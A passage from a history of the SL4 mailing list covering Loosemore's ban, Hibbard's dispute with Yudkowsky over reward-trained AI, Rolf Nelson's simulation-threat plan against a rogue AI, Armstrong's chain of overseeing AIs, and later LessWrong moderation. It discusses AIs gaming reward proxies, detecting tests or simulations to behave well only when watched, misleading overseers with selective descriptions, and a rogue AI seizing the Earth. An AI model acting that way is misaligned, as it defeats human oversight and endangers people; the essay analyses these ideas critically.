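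It was also probably wrong. One of the researchers Loosemore expected to take his side was Barbara Mellers, who had arbitrated between Hertwig and Kahneman. Yudkowsky had looked up two of the names, but not hers. Loosemore admitted he had a "limited understanding" of her work, so he may not have known about the arbitration, but he had heard of somebody who studied the conjunction fallacy.

About 29 hours later Loosemore posted part nine of his "Collected Writings on SL4". It repeated his message of 3 May almost unchanged under a new title, "What Happens When Humans are Not Perfectly Rational?". He kept the remark that somebody might already have done the experiment, although Yudkowsky had since told him that somebody had. The post did not answer Yudkowsky's criticism. Loosemore perhaps wanted newer members to judge his original argument without Yudkowsky's commentary. The number and contents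 of the other parts are unconfirmed.

Yudkowsky banned Loosemore within days. Luke Muehlhauser later cited message 15,895, which the archive dates to August 2006, as evidence of the reason. Message 15,789 dates from 25 August, so if the messages are numbered in order, members sent more than a hundred in a week or less. That is at least fifteen a day, compared with about nine a day over the whole summer.

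The exact wording of message 15,895 is unconfirmed, as is whether it was the ban notice. This account of Yudkowsky's reasons therefore relies on what people wrote later, mostly in 2012, when a public argument over whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations brought up the ban again.

### Two accounts of the ban

Loosemore said the institute had silenced a critic. He had objected since 2005 to its assumption that a superhuman AI would be driven by a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes so the AI can pursue the one with the highest score. He thought such a design was probably too unstable to reach human-level intelligence, and that a different way of motivating an AI might be stable enough to be safe. He said he was met with a long series of derogatory remarks, which ended in a slanderous tirade and a ban, and that Yudkowsky then told the other members to stop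 discussing him.

Loosemore said he had offered to submit the dispute to an outside expert, whom anyone on the list could propose, and to accept the expert's decision. By his account, Yudkowsky announced the ban only after this offer, and in the announcement quoted Loosemore out of context to make it seem he had said things he had not.

Muehlhauser, who was the institute's director by 2012, said Loosemore had been banned for dishonesty. In April of that year Loosemore had complained that LessWrong had sent his comments to the trash. Muehlhauser replied that readers had voted them down and the site had only collapsed them. He called the complaint misleading to the point of dishonesty, like the messages that got Loosemore banned from SL4, and linked to message 15,895. Loosemore denied that he had been dishonest in 2006 and said he had supplied evidence that Muehlhauser ignored.

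According to one person familiar with the quarrel, the charge of dishonesty arose because Loosemore seemed not to know a variant of the Wason task, a famous experiment in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. Yudkowsky concluded that he was lying about being a cognitive scientist. The same person thought this was a poor inference, because people forget obvious things in heated arguments and some cognitive scientists are incompetent. Loosemore had also volunteered that he did not teach graduate students, an odd admission for someone inventing credentials.

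That criticism seems right, because not knowing a famous experiment is fair evidence that a person hasn't read much about reasoning, but weak evidence that he is lying about his profession. If this was the reason for the ban, Yudkowsky went from declining to call Loosemore a bluffer to calling him a liar in less than a week.

Other people who had seen the quarrel, or read it later, were divided:

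- A subscriber who had read many of the messages said that Loosemore disagreed often and undiplomatically, and that Yudkowsky labelled him a stupid troll, "which he obviously was not", instead of dealing with his arguments.
- Another subscriber considered Yudkowsky basically correct but the ban "more than a little bit disproportionate".
- A third, who was sixteen at the time and could not follow all the technical details, thought it very unlikely that Yudkowsky had lied about what Loosemore said.
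- A reader who went through the debate in 2012 concluded that Loosemore mostly knew his subject, but seemed somewhat dishonest or at least very imprecise.

The subscriber who called the label unfair also remembered that people were disgusted and that many moved to a new list that Goertzel had started. The subscriber may have misremembered the order of events. A list for researchers working on general AI was already running in June 2006, when Hibbard sent his messages to both it and SL4. If the subscriber meant this list, the ban did not cause its creation.

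Loosemore's offer of arbitration also divided people. One commenter in 2012, who blamed both Loosemore and Yudkowsky, called it obnoxious to ask for an adjudicator when losing a scientific argument. But Hertwig and Kahneman had brought in an arbiter for a dispute about the same fallacy, and nobody thought less of them for it. Their arrangement worked because they first agreed on which results would count for each side. Loosemore was offering to accept an expert's opinion, which is quicker but settles less, especially since he and Yudkowsky disagreed about who the experts were. Even so, if Loosemore was right about the order of events, the timing of the ban was bad for Yudkowsky's reputation, because it let critics say that he feared the answer.

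### Hibbard's complaint, June 2006

Yudkowsky had handled another angry critic differently two months earlier. The second chapter he was writing for Bostrom's book used a 2001 article by Bill Hibbard as an example of technical failure. The article contained an early version of the happiness proposal that the two men had argued over in 2003. Yudkowsky raised much the same objection again, with molecular smiley faces in place of the mannequins.

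On 5 June Hibbard sent SL4 three complaints about the chapter. He said it compared his idea to a failed US Army experiment with neural networks, which he had never proposed to use. He also said it assumed that a superintelligence would make a mistake no human would make. His third complaint was that it ignored a newer design, from 2004, in which the machine would keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement or disagreement instead of relying on a fixed definition.

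In the army story, researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy weather. The story may be a legend, but this kind of failure does happen. Yudkowsky replied the next day that the problem was general, and that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake with the same photographs.

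He also explained why he had singled out Hibbard. The book's editors wanted him to quote particular people, and most of those who had made the same mistake had done so in conversation or by email. He thought it unfair to hold an email written in half an hour to the standards of a journal article, but Hibbard had published in a journal. He promised a footnote linking to any rebuttal Hibbard wrote, whatever else happened between them, and asked the members of the four lists for an outside opinion on what would be fair.

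In a second reply on 12 June, Yudkowsky gave a clearer version of his objection. Suppose trainers teach an AI by marking pictures of smiling people as good and pictures of dogs, cats and boats as bad. At least two rules fit these pictures equally well: only smiling humans are good, or anything shaped like a smile is good. The trainers cannot tell which rule the AI has learned, because none of the pictures shows a smile shape without a human. If it has learned the second, they find out only when the AI is powerful enough to make trillions of smiley faces, and by then their disapproval no longer has any effect.

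Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell a smiley face from a person, just as the network could tell any two photographs apart. But he argued that the pictures do not determine which things belong together as "good", and that more intelligence would not supply that information. He thought Hibbard's newer design had the same gap, since an AI that valued people's agreement might build tiny speakers that said "Yes! Good job!"

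Hibbard answered on 15 June that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that an AI rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn to do so. As in 2003, he thought the imagined mistake was too stupid for an intelligent machine to make. He thought Yudkowsky had to show that learning from rewards could not produce intelligence, because if it could, the resulting AI would understand people well enough.

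The objection about tiny speakers was stronger than Hibbard allowed, because understanding what people mean by agreement would not make an AI pursue it. Hibbard had a better case that he had been quoted unfairly. He had repudiated the fixed definition, and Yudkowsky kept the old passage mainly because it introduced the idea to outside readers more clearly than anything in the 2004 paper. But Yudkowsky also had a good reply, asking whether Hibbard would have objected if the chapter had praised the 2001 article.

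Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to consider a version of his plan with several safeguards, such as counting the dead as maximally unhappy so that the AI would have no reason to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky called this "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". In *Reply to AIRisk*, published on his own website, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than about truth.

Hibbard said he appreciated the footnote but would still be dissatisfied if the example stayed. Yudkowsky kept the example and added the footnote he had promised. It links to Hibbard's rebuttal, including the accusation about truth, and notes that the 2004 proposal superseded the one Yudkowsky had criticised. Yudkowsky also thanked Hibbard for his comments in the finished chapter.

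Relations later became friendly. In 2012 Hibbard published a note about an error in the 2001 article. That April, the day after Loosemore's complaint about LessWrong, Muehlhauser began a public exchange of letters with Hibbard that continued into May. In the exchange, published as *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, the two men still disagreed about how hard it would be to make a machine adopt human values. Hibbard thought that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn them. Muehlhauser replied that being able to learn values does not give a machine any motive to follow them, and compared the task to making the first atomic bomb "explode in the shape of an elephant". Hibbard conceded that he had no proof of a solution. In December the institute gave him a prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI (Hobson 2012, *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*).

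### Why Loosemore and not the others

SL4 had other quarrels, including a long argument over regulation between Hibbard and Yudkowsky in 2003, but no other ban can be confirmed with a name and a date. There may have been others, since few people would remember a short notice about an obscure member.

In August 2001, after an Extropian described how discussion on another list had descended into "world war 3", Yudkowsky made a note to himself to cut off any discussion of racism or sexism at once on any list he moderated. He added that he admired people who fought racism, but that a list could leave even an important moral question to others. The rule applied to the subject, whatever opinion a member held. It is unconfirmed whether he ever enforced it on SL4.

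Repetition explains Loosemore's ban better than his subject, his opinions or the length of his messages. His subject was well within SL4's scope. Hibbard also rejected the institute's technical plans, as well as its politics, and said so for at least three years. Hibbard's message of 15 June ran to about four thousand words, most of them quotations from earlier messages, and was roughly three times as long as part nine of Loosemore's collection. Loosemore, however, was sending the list a numbered series of his old messages in the middle of a quarrel. But the subscriber who found the ban disproportionate pointed out that another member had misunderstood arguments about Gödel's theorem for years, wasting many people's time, and had stayed.

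The remaining difference between Hibbard and Loosemore is in their conduct, mainly in what each asked for. Hibbard wanted readers to have his side of the story, and Yudkowsky could grant that with a footnote while still thinking him wrong. Loosemore wanted to establish that he was competent to judge the question, and he cited his training and contacts to show it. Yudkowsky could not accept that he was competent without retracting what he had told the whole list on 25 August. Once Loosemore's credentials were part of the argument, any mistake he made about psychology could look like evidence that he had lied about them.

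Loosemore's conduct, as Yudkowsky saw it, therefore probably explains the ban better than the content or length of his messages. A moderator with no stake in the quarrel might have told Loosemore to stop reposting old messages and Yudkowsky to stop calling him ignorant. Loosemore might have ignored the warning and been banned anyway, but the reason for the ban would not then have depended on who was right about Linda or on whether forgetting an experiment made someone a fraud.

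## The move to blogs and the end of the list, 2006 onward

Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality, opened in November 2006, less than three months after Yudkowsky banned Loosemore. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson were its main contributors, and for much of the next two years Yudkowsky posted there almost every day. People could read the blog and comment without subscribing. In late February and early March 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, where members could also publish their own posts. SL4 stayed open throughout, and it declined unevenly.

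### Traffic after August 2006

The archive's message numbers give a rough count up to the summer of 2008:

| Period | Messages | Messages a month |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2006 to August 2007 | 811 | about 68 |
| August 2007 to 11 March 2008 | 1,346 | about 200 |
| 11 March to 16 July 2008 | 1,298 | about 310 |

The exact day of the August 2007 message is unconfirmed, so the middle average could be anywhere from 183 to 212.

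Traffic fell by roughly three quarters in a year, from about 278 messages a month in the summer of 2006. More than a hundred of that year's 811 messages came in the week of the ban, leaving about two a day for the rest of the year. The ban and the new blog came so close together that these averages can't separate their effects.

The list then recovered, and in the spring of 2008 it was busier than before the ban, although Overcoming Bias had been open for well over a year.

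The record after July 2008 is thinner, but the out-of-sequence number on the message from April 2000, 21,261, allows a rough estimate. If somebody added the earliest mail to the archive after the main run of messages had ended, members sent at most about 2,000 messages after mid-July 2008. At the spring rate they would have sent that many by the end of January 2009, so on this assumption the second and final decline began around the time LessWrong opened, or a little before.

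### Rolf Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI

In August 2007, at the end of SL4's quiet year, Rolf Nelson posted a proposal to the list for frightening a dangerous AI into behaving well. He asked readers to pretend that only two futures were possible. Either somebody invents a Friendly AI in 2040, or somebody accidentally releases a rogue AI that year whose only goal is to calculate a number, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do this, which would kill everyone. Nelson asked what a person in 2007 could do about the second future if they couldn't make it less likely.

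Nelson's answer was to make a public promise. If the good future arrives, the person will ask the Friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and the same observations, and run it until it believes it is about to decide humanity's fate. If the copy attacks, the person will switch it off before it finishes calculating C. If it makes itself friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, the person will let it finish. A real rogue AI would have read about the promise on the internet and could not be sure it was not the copy, so it might hold back. Nelson claimed only a low but non-zero chance of success.

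He offered a second version in case a human could not think of the best threat. The person would ask the Friendly AI which promise would have worked best, then act as though they had made that promise in 2007.

Readers were still taking the plan apart on LessWrong years later. One objected that a rogue AI could alter itself so that it did not understand threats. Anyone who simulated it would then see that threatening it was pointless. Another commenter worked out when this would pay. Call the AI's chance of finishing C if it takes over the Earth P_b, its chance if it spares the Earth P_g, and the probability that it is real rather than simulated P_n. An AI that ignores the threat finishes only if it is real, so ignoring the threat is worthwhile only when

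P_b × P_n > P_g.

If destroying the Earth would raise the AI's chance of finishing only from 95% to 99%, the threat works once the AI thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that it is in a simulation.

It is harder to say whether it would have even a small doubt. One commenter pointed out that rogue AIs might want to calculate a vast number of things, such as the digits of pi or constants of interest only to a few mathematicians, and nobody could simulate them all. Another replied that a random sample would do. The first still thought each AI would have little reason to believe it was in the sample, but that seems mistaken. Suppose the good and bad futures are equally likely, and each good future contains one simulated rogue AI, chosen in proportion to how likely each kind was to arise. A rare kind of AI is then equally rare in simulations and in reality, so any rogue AI should give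 itself even odds of being simulated.

Two other objections are more damaging. An AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible may not count simulated ones. It would then lose nothing by attacking, because if it is in a simulation, nothing it does affects the number of real paper clips. The plan therefore needs an AI with a goal it can complete inside a simulation. The simulation must also be good enough to fool something far more intelligent than a human. One sceptic compared this to the car makers whose software detected an emissions test and made the engine run cleanly only during the test.

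A third commenter said she would answer any such threat with "Bring on the torture!" If she was real, nobody could carry the threat out, and if she was simulated, she would gladly suffer for the sake of the original. But Nelson had chosen an AI that could not reason this way. Its goal was for C to be finished, and a simulated computer that finishes C has really finished it, so switching off the copy would stop it from achieving that goal.

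Nelson seems to have known how fragile the idea was. *Things that could go wrong* (2007), a December post on what is apparently his blog, called it a possible "last line of defense" and listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering that it might be in a simulation, or its reasoning might depart from the ideal rules of probability.

According to one reader, the original plan fell a few steps short of making sense until a member called norman noman and other SL4 members reworked it in the same thread. In their version, the rogue AI and the Friendly AI simulate each other and cooperate across the possible futures, without anyone having to threaten first. A rogue AI that wins in one future spares humanity there, and in return a Friendly AI that wins in another completes the rogue AI's calculation.

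People continued to discuss Rolf Nelson's idea after the list ended. *Message to Any Future AI*, a paper by Alexey Turchin addressed partly to future AIs, has a section on "Rolf Nelson's attack" as part of its argument that an AI is probably in a simulation that tests how it treats people. One LessWrong commenter, reasoning that a future AI might read the thread, pledged to carry out both of Nelson's promises.

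### Other ideas from the last busy year

People still recommended SL4 to newcomers with ideas about AI. On 11 March 2008 Stuart Armstrong (2008), in *Chaining God*, asked the list to criticise a paper that people had advised him to post there. He especially wanted help with section seven, which listed ways the paper could be wrong.

Armstrong asked how humans could guide an AI far beyond their understanding. He proposed a chain of AIs leading from that AI down to humans, each somewhat less intelligent than the one above it. The chain would check at every step whether the top AI was trustworthy. The top AI would work out the likely results of adopting a particular moral system, and humans would decide whether they could accept those results. He thought this suited human abilities, since people are hopeless at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging a consequence once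 somebody describes it.

He called the procedure robust, but a chain can also pass errors along. If it had ten links, each with an independent 95% chance of checking the next one correctly, the whole chain would work about 60% of the time. The most intelligent member of the chain would also write the description of consequences, which could mislead people without containing anything false.

Four months later, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, applied an idea from business to AI. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which avoids some of those costs but adds the trouble of making employees and managers serve the owners' interests. Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without that trouble. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals,

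U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

and hand over everything they owned to it. Each original would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI really had the agreed goals. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI was running. If he was right, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

Minds that could not merge might rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party confirming that they had all done so. Dai noticed that this could stall when only two groups remained, because they would have no third party to trust. The merger may have a similar problem, since checking the new AI's goals does not show that each of the originals has handed over everything, and one could keep a copy of itself.

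### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

Armstrong and Dai could not simply have published these messages on Overcoming Bias, where a small group of contributors wrote the posts and everyone else commented. SL4 was still useful to outsiders who wanted to present long ideas of their own, which may be why the list could recover while the blog was flourishing.

LessWrong removed this advantage, since a member needed only a modest number of upvotes to publish a post. But it was a site about rationality, and for its first two months members were asked not to discuss the Singularity or human-level AI, so that those subjects would not take it over. The attitude lasted for some time after the request ended. One member told readers that LessWrong was the successor to Overcoming Bias, "not the SL4 mailing list", and not really the place to present ideas about Friendly AI.

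According to LessWrong's own history, this choice of subject goes back to SL4. On the list and in its chat room, Yudkowsky often expressed frustration that people could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem and failed, then went largely quiet to work on AI safety himself. When that went more slowly than he had hoped, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required, until others could continue the teaching without him.

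The blogs became the obvious place to ask for anyone who mainly wanted Yudkowsky's opinion. One commenter raised an idea with him on a blog after already posting it to SL4. The idea was to build an obedient AI that only answered questions, then ask it how to build a friendly one.

### The proposal to close the list

On 13 March 2011 Gwern Branwen, a writer who subscribed to SL4, proposed formally closing the list. He described it as long defunct and saw no shame in shutting it down. He suggested archiving the emails in a single file and then turning off the mailing list software. By his account, the response was "mixed (and muted)".

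In a second email, he compared SL4's activity with that of the Extropians' newer mailing list, Overcoming Bias, LessWrong, and discussion of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a popular fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing in instalments. He found LessWrong roughly a thousand times as active as SL4. The exact counts behind the comparison are unconfirmed.

Branwen then told LessWrong readers what he had done, joking that the announcement was almost spam, since anybody who cared would still be on SL4 and have seen the emails. One reader asked whether he would keep complaining until somebody closed the list. He answered by quoting the end of his second email, which said that he could go on posting statistics indefinitely but had made his case. He would wait a month for further discussion and then unsubscribe. He later reported that he had unsubscribed and that only spam had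 arrived in the meantime.

The participants in that discussion worried about the archive, and none defended SL4 as a place to post. One former subscriber, who had been linking to individual messages, did not object to ending new posts but asked that the old ones stay online. Another saw no need for a special file, because the archive consisted of ordinary web pages that would work even if the list did not.

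Whether anyone ever formally closed SL4 is unconfirmed. By then it made little practical difference.

### Why people stopped posting

Former members offered several explanations for the decline, but most describe conditions that already existed when the list was thriving. In July 2002, at its busiest, SL4 already required people to subscribe and had no voting. Repetition probably grew worse as the list aged, but it did not begin in 2008. These faults could still matter once people had an alternative. One former subscriber was willing to join a mailing list but expected that many potential readers would not be, and so commented on Overcoming Bias instead of posting to SL4.

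A mailing list could still survive the competition. A participant in the discussion of *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* recalled that the old Extropians list had technical trouble and restarted on a new platform. The new list was active enough in 2011 for Branwen to include in his comparison.

The timing of Yudkowsky's withdrawal fits the first fall in traffic fairly well. He was still writing long replies in August 2006, so any earlier break for research had ended by then. After November he had a daily blog to write. But the list recovered in 2008, which suggests either that it could run without much of his time or that he returned for a while. A monthly count of his messages in the archive would settle this.

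The first fall also fits the complaint that SL4 had too much moderation. At least one subscriber remembered people leaving in disgust after Loosemore's ban, and the following year was the quietest for which there are figures. Even if the ban drove people away, others had replaced them within eighteen months, so it can't be the main reason the list ended.

The opposite complaint, that there was too little moderation, applies better to the last years. When a list's owner stops paying attention, nobody keeps spam out. Spam also becomes more noticeable as real messages dwindle, since ten junk messages make up most of the mail when there are only two real ones. Spam probably helped end the list, but people had already left by then.

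LessWrong is the most convincing explanation for SL4's final decline. It offered members nearly everything SL4 did, it had a far larger audience, and SL4's founder was there. The timing fits closely but not exactly, because traffic on the list may have begun to fall several months before the site opened. Dai's writing also fits this explanation. By 2011 it was scattered across SL4, LessWrong and at least three other mailing lists, and an admirer complained that it was hard to find.

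### What voting and threading changed

LessWrong had the kind of buttons that Atkins had wanted at the foot of every Extropian post in 1999. Readers could vote each comment up or down. The site moved well-liked comments towards the top of the page and collapsed unpopular ones until a reader clicked on them.

A pointless message that takes ten seconds to read would waste nearly two hours of 660 mailing-list subscribers' combined time. On LessWrong, if the first twenty people to see it voted it down and the site then hid it, it would waste a little over three minutes in total. Those twenty readers would do part of a moderator's job without any of them having to read everything that came in. The author could still post, and could see the score and try again.

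Threading also helped, because LessWrong indented each reply under the comment it answered, so a reader could skip a tedious argument between two people and read the rest of the page. To spare subscribers such an argument on SL4, a moderator had to close the thread for everyone, including the two people who wanted to continue. Links helped with repetition, since every comment had its own address and a member could answer a familiar question by pointing to an old discussion. SL4's archive also had an address for each message, but a newcomer reading email would rarely see it.

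A former subscriber said that, apart from the repetition, the most frustrating thing on SL4 had been a member who persistently misunderstood basic computer science. Another reader reported that the same man was now on LessWrong, where his comments were being heavily downvoted. That reader had not opened the latest ones, which seemed to be about clock faces and the real number line, and was not inclined to be charitable given the man's history.

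Voting saved readers a good deal of time, but if the comment about clock faces had been correct, this reader would not have found out. Votes also did not stop the man from posting. Another commenter pointed out that some people keep posting confidently whatever their scores, and that readers don't always notice their mistakes or vote against them.

Voting did not prevent LessWrong from declining. By its own account, the site peaked in 2011–13 and reached a low point in 2016–17, when it had fewer posts and a little-used wiki. It later recovered under new management.

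### Yudkowsky's case for stronger moderation

In April 2009, about two months after LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky published the essay "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism". He argued that good online communities die mostly because they refuse to defend themselves, and that votes work only if people are willing to use them.

In his account, a fool joins a group of thoughtful people, and the conversation gets slightly worse. It gets worse if the fool writes a lot, or writes just well enough that others feel obliged to correct him. The old members stay because they have friends there, but the group no longer attracts new people of the same quality. When a second fool arrives, the two begin talking to each other. The members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave first, which lowers the quality again and gives the next most demanding members a reason to leave.

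Yudkowsky thought that groups that saw any removal as censorship were the most likely to let this happen. People learned this attitude in universities, he argued, without noticing that universities charge a great deal for entry and that students worry about their grades. He had grown up on parts of the internet where somebody always ran the server and was responsible for it. He cared about the freedom to choose a well-run place and to leave one whose owner he disliked.

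He admitted that he had often run the server himself, but said he also supported moderators who were his opponents, because in his experience they needed encouragement more than restraint. He had written much the same about the Extropians' moderators in 2000.

Yudkowsky's practical advice to readers was to trust their own judgment when voting down comments. A reader may hesitate to vote down a comment that seems poor, worrying that the real motive is disagreement or dislike of the author. Yudkowsky guessed that at least nine times out of ten the comment really was poor.

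The essay describes a real process, and its account of the order in which people leave is the most persuasive part. Yudkowsky's reasons to trust moderators are weaker. People can easily leave a forum with a bad owner when there are plenty of others to join, but in 2006 a critic of the Singularity Institute who wanted to reach the people building its plans had few alternatives to SL4. One wrong vote in ten is also tolerable if the errors are random, but the errors would do much more harm if they fell mostly on the same few critics.

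SL4's history fits the essay only in part. Its owner was willing to remove people, and the list's quietest measured year came after he had done so. The spam that arrived around 2011, which nobody stopped, is closer to what the essay describes.

### Deletions and bans on LessWrong

LessWrong's readers did much of the routine moderation, but its owners kept the power to overrule them. In July 2010 a member called Roko posted a thought experiment in which a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and forbade discussion of it, which made it famous. He thought the idea could do harm, and a low score would not have stopped people from reading it. One commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's experience on SL4 had influenced the decision.

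The thought experiment resembles Nelson's plan in reverse, with the AI making the threats. Whether Roko drew on the earlier discussion is unconfirmed.

In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, who ran the site by then, banned Said Achmiz, one of its most persistent critics, for three years. Habryka said he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to resolve complaints about him. Achmiz's comments were usually on topic and often popular, so voting had not solved the problem. Habryka objected that an author might need hours to answer a short, dismissive question that takes a minute to write, and that other readers would see silence as an admission of having no answer. He believed this had discouraged valuable people from writing on the site.

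Many members objected that a site about rationality needed people to ask authors for examples or for a plain statement of what a post meant, and that an author who could not reply had learned something useful. Authors could also already stop particular people from commenting on their posts.

Habryka's reasons did not depend on showing that Achmiz was dishonest or incompetent, unlike the reasons people later gave for Loosemore's ban. Habryka also explained his reasons at length and let members dispute them in public, whereas Loosemore said that Yudkowsky had told SL4 to stop discussing him. But the two cases raise a similar difficulty, since readers could see the hours an author spent answering Achmiz but not the mistakes that authors had avoided because they expected his questions.

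### What survives of the archive

Branwen did not expect SL4's website, sl4.org, to last. In 2011 he pointed out that the domain name alone would cost at least $8 a year, and he wanted the messages to remain available until 2070. He doubted that Yudkowsky would pay more than $600 for that, and guessed that the site would be gone by 2030 at the latest. (At exactly $8 a year the bill would come to about $470, so he was presumably allowing for higher prices.)

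Some partial copies already existed. The Internet Archive had SL4's messages up to February 2009. In May 2011 a LessWrong member downloaded the whole site and shared it as a compressed file.

Dai offered to put the list into Google Groups, a free service for storing and searching discussions, but he needed the original emails, and the downloaded copy contained only web pages. His own collection of SL4 mail went back only to 2002. He had asked Yudkowsky for the originals a few years earlier and received no reply.

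In August 2021 Richard Ngo (2021) offered, in *SL4 in more legible format*, to pay somebody to turn the archive into a single readable file. The official site was still working, so one member wrote a short program that downloaded every message and combined them into a 128-megabyte web page, which crashed one browser and was very slow in another. Someone else recommended a script that converts such pages back into an ordinary mailbox file, the format Dai had needed ten years before.

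Wei Dai now keeps a copy of the list's archive at sl4.weidai.com, where each message has its own page. Software generated the pages on 17 July 2013, according to their footers. He also hosts the archive of the old Extropians list, which stops about a year and a half before the archive of the newer Extropians list begins.
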